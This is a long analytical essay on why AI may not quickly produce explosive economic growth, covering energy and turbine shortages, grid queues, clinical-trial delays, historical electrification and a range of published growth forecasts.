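In their October 2025 conversation, Cowen asked Altman why companies don't just make more GPUs, the chips that run most AI. "Because we need to make more electrons," Altman replied, according to Conversations with Tyler. On this view, energy limits how many chips are worth making, because chips can't run without power. Cowen then asked what was stopping people from producing more electricity. Altman said they were working hard on it but named no obstacle.

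According to the International Energy Agency's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, data centres used 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2025, 17 per cent more than in 2024, and will use about 950 TWh in 2030. The increase from 2025 to 2030 equals 53 gigawatts of constant power, roughly the output of 50 large nuclear reactors. Even then, data centres would use only about 3 per cent of the world's electricity.

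Companies can put up data centre buildings quickly. According to the IEA's satellite tracking, the capacity of the most advanced AI data centres more than tripled in 18 months, which means it doubled in less than a year. That roughly matches the engineers' estimates for robot factories, though these data centres started from a small base and relied on existing factories and power plants.

The fast memory that AI chips need is also scarce, and the IEA expects it to stay scarce until at least the end of 2027. More electricity would not increase the supply. Altman could still be right about particular sites, where chips may sit unused until power is available, while memory limits the number of chips worldwide.

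His short-term answer to the energy shortage was natural gas, and gas plants need turbines. The IEA reports that turbine orders rose by 70 per cent in 2025. In July, *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW* (Martucci, 2026) reported that GE Vernova, one of the largest manufacturers, was taking reservations for delivery in 2031. The company plans to make 30 GW a year by 2030, and even at that rate the 116 GW backlog would take nearly four years to fill. MarketBeat's *GE Vernova Raises Gas Contract Outlook, Sees $250 Billion Backlog by 2027* (2026) reports that the chief executive expects the company to have sold, by the end of 2027, its entire output through 2032.

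Engineers have known how to generate electricity with gas turbines since the 1930s, but expanding the factories that build them takes time. New machines in these factories usually need six to 12 months after installation to reach their planned output. Spending more increases supply only slowly. The investment company SoftBank has already paid more than half the price of nearly 8 GW of equipment for a site in Ohio, but the manufacturer, GE Vernova, won't ship much of it until 2028 and 2029.

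Some developers avoid the wait for a grid connection by building gas plants next to their data centres. But a data centre off the grid needs spare generators, and the IEA calculates that such plants have to be 30 to 70 per cent larger than the demand they serve. A 1 GW data centre would need up to 1.7 GW of generating equipment, which makes the turbine shortage worse. Only about a fifth of such projects in the United States have started clearing land or building.

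### The queue for the grid

In the United States, anyone who wants to connect a large power plant to the grid joins a queue while the grid operator studies whether the lines can carry its output. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory counted 2,061 GW of generators and storage in the queues in its 2026 survey, according to the American Public Power Association. The median project takes well over three years to get a connection agreement and more than five to start operating. Advanced Energy United (2026), a business association, puts the median time in the queue at 60 months in 2025, up from 20 months in 2005, even though engineers already knew how to connect power plants in 2005.

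Developers never build most of the projects in the queue. Of the capacity they applied to connect between 2000 and 2020, only 13 per cent was running by the end of 2025, and 75 per cent had been withdrawn. If developers build 13 per cent of the capacity now in the queue, they will add 268 GW, about as much as the United States would build in five years at its 2025 rate.

These withdrawals also delay the serious projects. Suppose three power plants would share the cost of a new line. If one developer drops out, the operator may have to repeat its study and divide the cost between the other two, and one of them could then drop out too. In 2023 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) told operators to study projects in groups and to charge deposits and withdrawal penalties.

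Some queues have since become much shorter. Wilson (2026), in *US interconnection queue reforms make impact as withdrawn capacity tops 1.8 TW*, reports that the queue at PJM, which runs the grid in much of the eastern United States, shrank from 424 GW in 2023 to 31 GW in June 2026. But PJM had closed its queue to new projects in 2022, and a project can leave a queue without producing any electricity. In the first round of the reformed process, 715 projects totalling more than 200 GW qualified for study. Several regions signed agreements for a record amount of capacity in 2025, which is better evidence of progress, though more than 40 per cent of projects withdraw after signing.

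A developer can wait for a turbine, a grid connection and permits at the same time. In the simplest case, construction starts when the last of them arrives:

total time = longest wait + construction time

Suppose the turbine takes five years, the connection four and the permits two, and construction then takes another two.

| Change | Longest wait | Total time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 years, for the turbine | 7 years |
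| Permits are instantaneous | 5 years, for the turbine | 7 years |
| The connection is instantaneous | 5 years, for the turbine | 7 years |
| The turbine takes half as long | 4 years, for the connection | 6 years |
| All three take half as long | 2.5 years, for the turbine | 4.5 years |

Shortening one of several overlapping waits may save no time until the others shrink too, whereas shortening any step in a sequence saves time. A good reform could therefore look useless for years, and AI that did all the permit work in a minute would not bring this power plant into service any sooner.

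### China builds ten times as much

Chinese and American engineers know much the same technologies, so differences in how much the two countries build must come largely from other causes. Courthouse News' *China added record wind and solar power in 2025, data shows* (2026) gives official Chinese figures, and the EIA gives the American ones.

| Added in 2025 | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
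| All capacity | 543 GW | 53 GW |
| Solar | 315 GW | 27 GW |
| All capacity, per person | about 390 watts | about 155 watts |

The American total was the highest since 2002, but China added ten times as much, or two and a half times as much per person. The comparison is rough, because the American total includes batteries, which only store electricity, and leaves out small rooftop solar systems. Solar panels also produce full power for only a small part of the year. At recent Chinese averages, the solar and wind capacity that China added in 2025 would generate about 585 TWh a year. The IEA expects data centres' annual demand worldwide to grow by less than that, 465 TWh, by 2030. On this projection, the world can build generators fast enough for AI, but not necessarily where American companies want them.

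Demand explains part of the difference. American electricity use hardly grew for more than a decade before 2021, so companies had little reason to build. It rose by 2.1 per cent in 2025, and the IEA's *The Age of Electricity has arrived, underpinned by strong demand growth* forecasts a further rise of more than 420 TWh over five years. American developers planned to add about 85 GW of capacity in 2026, which would be a record.

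China's own record shows how much prices and rules matter. pv magazine's *Chinese PV Industry Brief* (2026) reports that China added about 124 GW of solar power in the first ten months of 2026, an average monthly rate less than half that of 2025. In June 2025 the government had stopped guaranteeing fixed prices for new solar and wind farms, and developers had rushed to finish projects before the change. Afterwards they had less incentive to build, although their panels and skills were the same.

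Power use also doesn't necessarily grow in proportion to capacity. According to WAM's *China’s installed power capacity reaches 4.16 billion kilowatts* (2026), Chinese capacity grew by 10.9 per cent in the year to October 2026, while the average plant ran for 8 per cent fewer hours. Hours fell partly because solar panels, which generate nothing at night, make up a growing share of capacity.

Nuclear construction gives a closer comparison. The American Nuclear Society's *China’s nuclear power capacity nearly doubled in 10 years* (2026) reports that reactors finished between 2012 and 2021 took an average of six years to build in China and nine worldwide. China now accounts for more than 49 per cent of the world's nuclear construction. China and the United States have both built the AP1000, an American design. China's first took about nine years, from 2009 to 2018, and America's first took about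 ten, from 2013 to 2023. Chinese builders were only slightly faster with an unfamiliar design, which suggests that much of their usual advantage comes from practice.

Americans once had practice building reactors too. Congressman Brett Guthrie, quoted by the American Nuclear Society, said the country added 80 GW of nuclear power in 14 years, as recently as 30 years ago. American engineers today have better computers and the old drawings, but few have built a reactor.

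The two countries' knowledge is less alike than it first seems, because practice is a kind of knowledge. *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve*, a 2023 essay in The Gradient, quotes the writer Dan Wang on *process knowledge*, which is hard to write down as instructions. For example, someone who has never cooked will probably make a poor dinner even from a very detailed recipe. AI might spread such knowledge by watching experienced crews and advising new ones, but it would need access to the experienced crews, and most crews with recent nuclear construction experience are in China.

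### Little sign yet of faster construction

AI has not yet clearly shortened any of these waits. The American Public Power Association reports that many grid operators are adopting AI and other software to speed up their studies, but it gives no figure for the time saved. Berkeley Lab thinks it is too early to fully judge even the 2023 reforms. If waiting times fall, it will be hard to tell how much software contributed, because operators changed their rules at the same time.

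Energy companies told the IEA that a lack of digital skills was their biggest barrier to using more AI. Access to data is another problem, because policies that make electricity data open cover only 10 per cent of the world's electricity consumption. The IEA thinks AI could help operators get more capacity from existing lines. If that let them put off building a new line, it would matter more than a quicker study.

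The IEA estimates that improvements in software and chips have so far cut the energy each AI task needs at least tenfold a year. To that extent, ideas have replaced energy. Total energy consumption still rose, because more people used AI and gave it harder work. Making a video or running an agent can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as answering a simple question.

### A vaccine in eleven months

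In 2020 governments and companies showed how much delay they could remove from medical research. The fastest vaccine until then, against mumps, had taken about four years to develop in the 1960s. Chinese scientists published the genetic sequence of the Covid-19 virus on 11 January 2020. The biotechnology company Moderna and the US National Institutes of Health settled on a vaccine design two days later.

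| Moderna's vaccine | Date in 2020 | Days after the sequence |
|---|---|---|
| Design complete | 13 January | 2 |
| First batch for trials complete | 7 February | 27 |
| First volunteer injected | 16 March | 65 |
| Phase 3, the large final trial, begins | 27 July | 198 |
| Emergency authorisation in the United States | 18 December | 342 |

The design took less than 1 per cent of the time, so doing it instantly would have saved two days. But it was quick only because researchers had already spent years on the difficult parts. They had learned from work on related viruses how to hold the virus's surface protein in the right shape, and they knew how to alter RNA so that the body would tolerate it. More intelligence might have shortened that earlier work.

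Money and flexible rules removed much of the usual delay, and neither required a scientific discovery. Companies normally wait for the results of one trial before they pay for the next, and they build up production only once a product looks likely to succeed. In 2020 the American government paid for doses in advance, knowing that it would have to throw them away if the vaccine failed. Companies overlapped their trials, and regulators examined results as they came in.

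Biology set other delays. Volunteers had two injections 28 days apart, and researchers then had to wait for some of them to catch the disease. About 30,000 people took part in Moderna's final trial, and half received a placebo. Suppose a fraction r of the placebo group falls ill each month and the vaccine prevents 95 per cent of cases. Then

cases per month = 15,000 × r × 1.05

The trial reaches 150 cases in about two months if r is 0.5 per cent, but takes 19 months if r is 0.05 per cent. It was fast partly because the epidemic was so bad. Twice as many volunteers would have halved the wait for cases, so more money could have shortened the trial, but not the gap between injections. The US regulator also required about two months of safety data after the second injection, because most serious side effects of vaccines appear within weeks.

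Researchers could have avoided the wait for infections by deliberately infecting vaccinated volunteers. People had thought of this by early 2020. The obstacle was whether it was right to infect someone with a disease that doctors could not reliably treat. Amodei expects intelligence to find ways around slow steps like this, but finding one did not settle that ethical question. British scientists infected unvaccinated volunteers in 2021, after the first vaccines were in use.

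Covid-19 was an unusually favourable case for vaccine development, with a suitable target, ample funding and plenty of infections. Researchers identified HIV in 1983 and still have no vaccine, despite decades of funding and many trials. That delay comes largely from not knowing what would work, and this is the problem better thinking could help with most.

### A drug that AI helped to design

Most medicines are slower to test because the diseases they treat develop slowly. Rentosertib, for example, is a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, in which scar tissue gradually stiffens the lungs. Insilico Medicine used AI to choose the drug's target protein and design the molecule. It began the work in 2019 and had a candidate ready for formal safety studies about 18 months later.

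Insilico Medicine announced in September 2026 that it had dosed the first patient in its Phase 3 trial on the 9th. The lead investigator expects approval to take three to four years if things go well, which means late 2029 or 2030. The whole process would then have taken about eleven years. If AI had done the first 18 months of work in an afternoon, the process would still have taken more than nine years.

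An earlier 12-week trial had 71 patients. Lung capacity rose by an average of 98 millilitres in the group on the highest dose and fell by 20 in the placebo group. The result is encouraging but far from conclusive, because each group had fewer than 20 patients.

A larger trial can be shorter, but only up to a point. Suppose untreated patients lose 200 millilitres of lung capacity a year and a drug halves the loss. The two groups then differ by 100 millilitres after a year, but by only 25 after three months. The number of patients needed to detect a difference is roughly

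patients needed ∝ 1 / difference²

The three-month trial would therefore need 16 times as many patients if individual results varied as much as before. Finding that many people with a rare disease could take longer than the nine months saved, and the shorter trial would miss any harm that appeared later.

AI might help more by choosing better drugs than by speeding up trials. About nine in ten drugs that enter human trials never reach the market. If AI raised the success rate from 10 to 20 per cent, the same number of trials would produce twice as many treatments, though each would take as long as before to reach patients. Rentosertib alone isn't enough to tell whether AI has raised the success rate, which has to be measured across many drugs.

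### Electric motors in buildings made for steam

Thomas Edison opened his first power station in New York in 1882, but American factories gained little from electricity for decades. The economic historian Paul David explained the delay in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). In 1899 electric motors provided less than 5 per cent of the power that drove factory machinery, and their share did not reach half until about 1920. Productivity growth in manufacturing then rose sharply in the 1920s.

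In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned shafts along the ceilings, and belts carried the motion down to each machine. Owners built upwards to keep the shafts short, and placed machines according to how much power they needed. At first, many owners replaced the steam engine with a large electric motor and kept the shafts, which saved some fuel but changed little else.

The larger gains came when each machine had its own motor. Owners could then arrange machines in the order of the work, in light single-storey buildings, and stop one machine without stopping the rest. They often needed a new factory for this. David attributes about half of the acceleration in manufacturing productivity in the 1920s to the spread of these motors, though that is a statistical association and other things changed in the same decade.

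Many owners had good reason to wait. Suppose an old factory makes a product for $80 in wages and fuel, and the owner has already paid for the building. An electric factory would cut wages and fuel to $60 but add $30 per product for construction, a total of $90, so the owner keeps the old factory. A new firm would pay the $30 for either kind of factory, so it builds the electric one, which brings its total to $90 instead of $110. David found that electrification came sooner in industries that were expanding and needed new buildings.

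Ignorance also caused part of the delay. Engineers and architects took years to work out how to design an electric factory, and AI could have helped them. But even a perfect design would not have changed the owner's comparison of $80 with $90. If cheap robot builders had cut the cost of construction from $30 to $10 per product, the new factory would have cost $70 per product and the owner would have replaced the old one at once. Abundant physical labour could therefore do more than abundant thinking to speed up the replacement of old buildings and machines.

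David wrote when economists were wondering why computers had not raised productivity, and he suggested that computers, like factory electrification, might need decades to do so. American productivity growth recovered from 1995, which is consistent with his comparison, but one successful prediction doesn't show that every general technology follows the same pattern.

People also remember cases like these because of the long wait. Someone looking for fast adoption would choose ChatGPT. Altman told Cowen that a tenth of the world was using it each week less than three years after its release. It required no new factories from its users, who already had phones and computers. To find out how common long delays are, researchers would have to pick inventions before knowing how they turned out.

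Data on whole countries are less selective than case studies. The Gradient's essay cites work by the economists Diego Comin and Martí Mestieri, who found that differences in how intensively countries use new technologies account for much of the variation in incomes in the twentieth century. That suggests slow adoption generally lowers incomes, although rich countries can also afford to use more technology.

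### Whether institutions can speed up

An optimist can answer that people made the rules and can change them. Germany opened its first terminal for importing liquefied gas in December 2022, less than ten months after the government announced plans for one. An emergency law shortened environmental reviews, and Germany saved further time by hiring a ship that already had the necessary equipment.

The United States has now changed its rules without an emergency on that scale. CBS News' *Trump signs sweeping bipartisan permitting reform bill aimed at boosting energy projects* reports that the president signed the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (BAAJA) on 3 December 2026. According to National Law Review's *Top Ten Things to Know About BAAJA*, agencies have one year to complete a shorter environmental assessment and two years to complete a full one. Opponents have 150 days to sue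 under the main environmental laws. If a court finds a mistake in the environmental review, construction can normally continue while the agency corrects it.

Power lines could gain the most from the Act because they cross so many jurisdictions. Grist's *Transmission lines are the big winner of new permitting reform bill* gives the example of SunZia, a line that carries wind power from New Mexico and spent nearly two decades on permits and lawsuits. The Act lets developers turn to FERC if a state has not approved a line within a year. It also waives environmental review for projects that hang better cables along existing routes. A 2024 study that Grist cites found that using such cables widely could quadruple the pace of grid expansion by 2035. Better cables are an example of knowledge making up for a shortage of land and consent.

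The energy secretary, Chris Wright, said that permits alone were holding up more than a trillion dollars of projects. If he is right, construction should increase soon, but projects that also need a gas turbine will still have to wait for one (see the table of overlapping delays). The reform will also take time, since FERC has to write roughly seven new sets of rules in a year and a half.

States can also compete. The main Texas grid lies outside most of FERC's authority, and its operator connects new plants before building every line they might need, then cuts their output when the lines are full. Wilson reports that its connection queue grew from 245 GW in 2023 to 421 GW in June 2026. A long queue proves little, but the EIA found that developers planned to build 40 per cent of the country's new large solar capacity for 2026 in Texas. Other states can copy what works there, though Texas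 also benefits from cheap land and strong sunshine.

Faster approval doesn't guarantee public consent. Many environmental groups and Native American tribes opposed BAAJA, and for them some of the delay was a chance to protect land and water. Breakthrough Journal (2026), which supports reform, says that states have passed hundreds of housing and energy permitting bills in two years, but also that the public is turning against data centres and solar farms. BAAJA is meant to reduce one source of resentment by making data centres pay for the new lines and power plants they need. Altman told Cowen that people might resist fusion if it cost the same as gas, but would adopt it very fast at a tenth of the price.

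AI could help officials review applications, but it can also help opponents object to them. The Gradient's essay quotes the journalist Callum Williams, who points out that a neighbour can use GPT-4 to write a 1,000-word objection to a planning application in five minutes, and someone then has to answer it. As with reports of software flaws, the backlog grows if AI adds objections faster than it helps officials answer them. Opponents can still write as many objections as they like before BAAJA's deadline for suing.

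## Forecasts of economic growth and the record so far

Growth forecasters have to judge how much delays like these would slow the whole economy. Published forecasts of how much AI will add to annual growth over the next decade range from 0.1 to 30 per cent, according to AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026).

Growth rates are easy to misjudge. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, suggest deciding first how much richer people will be in 15 years, and only then working out the rate:

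growth rate = (final income / initial income)^(1/15) − 1

Doubling income in 15 years takes average growth of 4.7 per cent a year, and a tenfold rise takes 16.6 per cent. Growth today is about 2 per cent. If it stayed there for five years, it would have to average 6.1 per cent over the next ten for income to still double in 15 years.

### From 0.07 points to 30 per cent

Cunningham (2025), in *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth*, collected 14 forecasts published since March 2023. Daron Acemoglu's is the lowest. He assumed that AI could affect 20 per cent of tasks, that firms would profitably automate 23 per cent of those within ten years, and that this would save 27 per cent of the labour cost. Labour makes up a little over half of total cost, so productivity rises by

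0.20 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.57 ≈ 0.7 per cent over ten years,

or 0.07 percentage points a year. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel put values from other studies into the same kind of formula and got a median of 0.68 points a year, almost ten times as much. They also calculated what AI would add if it matched earlier booms. The answer was 0.8 points for American computing around 2000 and 1.3 points for European electrification in the 1920s.

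Acemoglu's 23 per cent comes from a study of computer vision, not language models. The Penn Wharton Budget Model and IMF economists studying Europe used the same number, so the agreement among these low forecasts is weak evidence that they are right. The economist Tyler Cowen, quoted in Hindustan Times' *Meet the world's top AI-pilled economists*, says the gains look small because Acemoglu assumes that AI won't do anything new.

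The high forecasts come from people at AI companies and from models in which machines can do nearly all work. Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh calculated that full automation within 20 years would raise growth to about 18 per cent a year. Epoch AI's model gives 30 per cent by 2035, though its lead author, Ege Erdil, says he doesn't expect growth that fast in the United States within ten years. Dario Amodei has said that AI could push growth in rich countries to 10 or 15 per cent. e15's *Umělá inteligence nastupuje, ale k 15procentnímu růstu má daleko* also quotes him as saying that there is no scientific way to calculate such numbers. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote that the coming decade could bring growth of 30 per cent a year or more.

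The table shows how much output would grow if each rate lasted ten years. Where a forecast gives only the extra growth from AI, the calculation adds it to 2 per cent.

| Forecast | Growth and horizon | Output after ten years | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| No effect from AI | 2% a year | 1.22 times | Growth continues at about its recent rate |
| Acemoglu | 0.07 points extra for ten years | 1.23 times | Firms automate 4.6% of tasks |
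| Penn Wharton | 0.15 points extra until 2035 | 1.24 times | AI affects about 10% of GDP and spreads slowly |
| Aghion and Bunel | 0.68 to 1.3 points extra for ten years | 1.30 to 1.38 times | AI affects more tasks, or matches earlier booms |
| Amodei | 10 to 15% a year, no fixed date | 2.6 to 4.0 times | No formal model |
| Korinek and Suh | 18% a year, within 20 years | 5.2 times | Machines do all work |
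| Epoch AI | 30% a year by 2035 | 13.8 times | Investment in computing may exceed 10% of world output |
| Aschenbrenner | 30% a year or more, in the coming decade | at least 13.8 times | AI far exceeds human ability |

Official forecasts are close to the first row. Faster, Please!'s *AI's phony war?* reports that the Congressional Budget Office and the Federal Reserve both expect growth below 2 per cent over the next decade, and that Goldman Sachs expects just over 2 per cent. In 2023 Goldman's economists wrote that AI could add 1.5 percentage points a year for ten years, but they were describing the decade after most businesses adopt it, which may not have begun.

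Some high forecasts don't follow from their assumptions. The investor Cathie Wood predicted double-digit American growth, citing a 25-fold rise in a year in the number of tokens (pieces of text) that AI models process. According to 虎嗅网's *AI正在重写经济增长* (2026), her firm assumes that productivity will grow by 5 to 7 per cent and labour by about 1 per cent, which adds up to only 6 to 8 per cent. Token counts are also a poor guide to output. If the price of a token fell by 90 per cent while use rose 25-fold, spending on tokens rose only 2.5-fold.

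### Anthropic's three scenarios

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), published by Anthropic, shows how much would have to change by 2030 for growth to reach 15 per cent. Co-author Charles Jones's simulations with Tonetti start much more slowly. The scenarios are not predictions, and the paper gives no probabilities for them.

| In 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
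|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks AI could affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of that work done with AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Productivity gain where people use AI | 35% | 57% | about 120% |
| GDP growth | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| GDP compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32% |
| Buildings and equipment compared with no AI | +2.3% | +14% | +56% |
| Unemployment | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

Faster discovery accounts for hardly any of the growth in the extreme scenario. Physical tasks still hold back research, so the stock of ideas in 2030 is only 0.6 per cent larger than it would have been without AI. Korinek and colleagues regard this as a lower bound, since the model omits some of the ways AI could speed up its own improvement. It also leaves out advances in robotics.

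The figure for buildings and equipment is harder to believe. Companies would have to add the equivalent of more than half of the normal stock in about three and a half years, and in the model, this capital has a higher price but no construction delays. Much of it could be computers, but those need electricity, which the turbine shortage alone could delay for years.

### When economists and AI experts give numbers

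The two camps disagree less than they seem to. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 *superforecasters* (people with a record of very accurate predictions) and 401 members of the public to forecast the American economy. About half of the AI experts worked in industry and half in policy. Participants first gave their overall forecasts, then forecasts assuming slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, matches them on cost and reliability, and can finish years of research in months or days.

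| Median forecast of annual GDP growth | 2025–2029, overall | 2025–2029, rapid AI progress | 2045–2049, overall | 2045–2049, rapid AI progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| General public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

The groups' forecasts for the next few years are almost identical. They differ most about the late 2040s if progress is rapid, when the economy would double every 13 years at the AI experts' rate and every 20 years at the economists'. Even the AI experts' median growth rate is about half of Amodei's lower figure.

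On average, economists gave the rapid scenario a 14 per cent chance. The reason they gave most often for their modest growth forecasts was that electricity, cars and computers took decades to spread. Some also mentioned shortages of energy, chips and data centres, although the median economist expects AI to use only 7.4 per cent of American electricity in 2030 even if progress is rapid.

These medians may be too cautious. The survey form displayed past growth rates prominently, which could have pulled answers towards them. Only about 3 per cent of the experts whom Karger and colleagues contacted completed the survey, and those with the most extreme views may not have taken part. The survey closed in February 2026, before AI solved hundreds of open mathematical problems.

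Forecasts also depend on how researchers ask the question. Korinek and colleagues surveyed 10,980 American adults in August 2026, asking what AI would be able to do and how much people would use it, and calculated growth from the answers. The median answers produced a result close to the substantial scenario, in which growth reaches 5.4 per cent. In the other survey, which asked directly for a growth rate, the public gave 2.4 per cent.

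Cunningham concluded that forecasters disagree about how capable AI will become, not about economics. Karger and colleagues found the opposite among economists. For growth up to 2030, about 79 per cent of the variation in their forecasts reflects each economist's own uncertainty within a scenario. Another 16 per cent comes from disagreement about what a given level of AI would do to the economy, and only 0.3 per cent from disagreement about which level will arrive. But two people may picture very different machines when they imagine "rapid" progress, and this method would count that difference as a disagreement about economics. Cunningham's explanation could still be right for the gap between economists and the heads of AI companies.

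### Five assumptions behind double-digit growth

Moll and Imas expect AI's abilities to keep growing explosively, and they accept that standard growth theory allows double-digit growth. But they consider growth above 10 per cent extremely unlikely within 10 to 15 years, because they think five assumptions would all have to hold:

1. AI automates work quickly and throughout the economy.
2. People keep spending a lot on whatever machines produce.
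3. Someone buys the extra output, and firms invest to produce it.
4. Cyberattacks that use AI don't destroy much economic value.
5. AI automates research, and technology improves explosively as a result.

The second assumption is hard to meet because of Baumol's cost disease, which shrinks the share of spending that goes to automated goods. Suppose the output of everything machines can't produce grows by 2 per cent a year. If automated goods make up half of spending, their output has to grow by 18 per cent a year for the whole economy to grow by 10 per cent. If their share falls to a quarter, their output has to grow by 34 per cent a year.

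The fifth assumption seems unnecessary, at least for a few years of very fast growth. Anthropic's extreme scenario reaches 15.4 per cent with almost no help from faster research, and Binder's robot economy doubles in under a year with 2017 technology. The assumptions also tend to hold or fail together, because AI that could quickly automate the whole economy could probably automate research as well. If each had a 60 per cent chance, the chance of all five holding would therefore be higher than the 8 per cent expected if they were independent.

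Moll and Imas suggest a baseline of 4 to 5 per cent growth a year, which would roughly double income in 15 years. They have also bet that American output per person will grow by less than 15 per cent in every year through 2033. They would win even if growth reached 12 per cent, so the bet is a better test of Aschenbrenner's forecast than of Amodei's.

### Which part of history to start from

Charles Jones, quoted in Conversable Economist, gives a reason to expect slow change. Computers, the internet and the other great inventions of the past 150 years transformed living standards, yet American growth stayed near 2 per cent a year. He suggests that the economy may have needed all of them just to keep growing at that rate. AI could then be the next invention that maintains the trend.

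*Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson, 2021) gives the best answer to this. Davidson agrees that growth in the leading economies has been steady for 150 years, but points out that world growth accelerated greatly over the previous 10,000. Like Kremer, he explains the acceleration by a feedback loop in which more people produced more ideas, and those ideas raised output enough to support more people. The loop broke when people began having fewer children as they grew richer. If AI can do people's work, economies can again use their output to add workers, by building more AI. They could not do this during the past 150 years, so that period is a poor guide to what would follow.

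The population figures behind the long acceleration in Davidson's argument are very poor, as Garfinkel found, and the argument doesn't show when explosive growth would begin. Davidson was asking about explosive growth by 2100, whereas Moll and Imas decline to argue about 2080 or 2100, so they could all be right. Anyone who expects explosive growth in the 2030s also has to show that machines will take over most physical work within a few years.

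In a debate in Asterisk, *The Great Inflection?*, the AI researcher Tamay Besiroglu says that double-digit growth has happened many times in countries catching up with richer ones. Their growth shows that people can build factories and power plants very fast, but not that they can invent things as fast, because those countries could copy existing technology. Coey suggests that better machines might also make people more productive at the tasks that hold back growth, if people and machines do those tasks together.

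Asterisk's *Why can't technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) suggests that the two groups differ because they start from different beliefs, not because they disagree about AI. For example, an economist who starts from the past 150 years might give explosive growth a 1 per cent chance, while a technologist gives it 50 per cent. If both then see evidence that is five times as likely if explosive growth is coming as if it is not, correct reasoning raises the economist's estimate to about 5 per cent and the technologist's to 83 per cent.

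### What the American figures show

American output grew at an annual rate of 1.5 per cent in the second quarter of 2026, below the 2.1 per cent that forecasters had expected, according to 虎嗅网. Consumer spending and private fixed investment together grew faster, at a rate of 3.9 per cent (Zacks, 2026).

Productivity grew by 1.6 per cent in 2023 and 2.3 per cent in 2024. Fortune (2026) cites an estimate by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis that generative AI had raised productivity by 1.1 per cent by late 2024, compared with 2022. That would be more than a quarter of the total increase over those two years, though Fortune calls it modest. The estimate relies on workers' reports of the time they saved, and METR's first trial showed that such reports can be very inaccurate.

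In February 2026, The Straits Times' *AI may be starting to show up in the productivity data* described strong productivity growth in Britain and the United States as a hopeful sign. But Kansas City Fed research cited in Fortune found that a few industries accounted for most of the American gains, even though AI use was spreading more widely.

Spending on AI is easier to see than its benefits. Building a data centre adds to output during construction, whether or not its AI turns out to be useful. Estimates of even this effect differ widely. The blog post *The Lag* contrasts a St. Louis Fed estimate that AI-related investment accounted for 39 per cent of American growth in the first nine months of 2025 with the Goldman Sachs chief economist's statement that AI investment contributed "basically zero" over the year.

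Imports probably explain much of the difference. If a company spends $100 million on a data centre, including $70 million on imported chips, investment rises by $100 million but American output rises by only $30 million, because the other $70 million adds to output abroad. Consistent with this, *IMF says AI investment is keeping global growth near 3%* (Stan, 2026) reports that Asian hardware makers are gaining the most from the boom.

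Some of AI's benefit may be missing from the figures. The Adam Smith Institute's *We don't believe the productivity numbers about AI* points out that productivity statistics count the hours people spend creating a free service but not its value to users. Trammell, in *GDP and prosperity across technology paths*, thinks economists could in principle correct for free goods, though GDP would still be an unreliable measure of prosperity. This gap mainly concerns consumers' use of AI. If a law firm uses AI to handle more cases, its extra sales count as output.

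### Why slow growth fits both views

Even very powerful AI would have little effect on national economic figures while people use it for only a small share of their work. Korinek and colleagues estimate that in mid-2026 AI could affect about 14 per cent of tasks and that people used it for about a tenth of that work, or 1.4 per cent of all work. At the gains they assume, this raises productivity by roughly half a per cent. That is about half the St. Louis Fed's estimate for late 2024, so even the current effect is very uncertain.

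Adopting AI can also lower measured productivity at first. If a firm with 100 employees assigns five of them to reorganise its data for AI, it has five fewer people serving customers, and the statistics may not count the new system as output. Economists call the dip and later rise a *productivity J-curve*, and *AI anxiety*, published in Faster, Please!, gives it as one reason to expect delays.

Anthropic's three scenarios start from the same point in mid-2026 and differ by only a few tenths of a per cent of GDP before then. Almost all of the divergence comes after 2027. The present figures are therefore about equally likely whether AI adds less than half a point to growth by 2030 or growth reaches 15 per cent, so they are weak evidence for either outcome.

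That will change quickly if the extreme scenario is right, since it puts American output 40 per cent higher at the start of 2030 than in mid-2026. Growth of about 2 per cent through 2028 would rule out that timetable, but not explosive growth in a later decade. Another forecast can be tested sooner. The Tribune's *AI could double US GDP growth to 4% next year* reports that Elon Musk guessed in September 2026 that AI would roughly double American growth to 4 per cent in 2027. Growth of 4 per cent would be only weak evidence for forecasts of faster growth, since it could come from building data centres. American growth reached 4.7 per cent in 1999, during the dot-com boom, but later fell.
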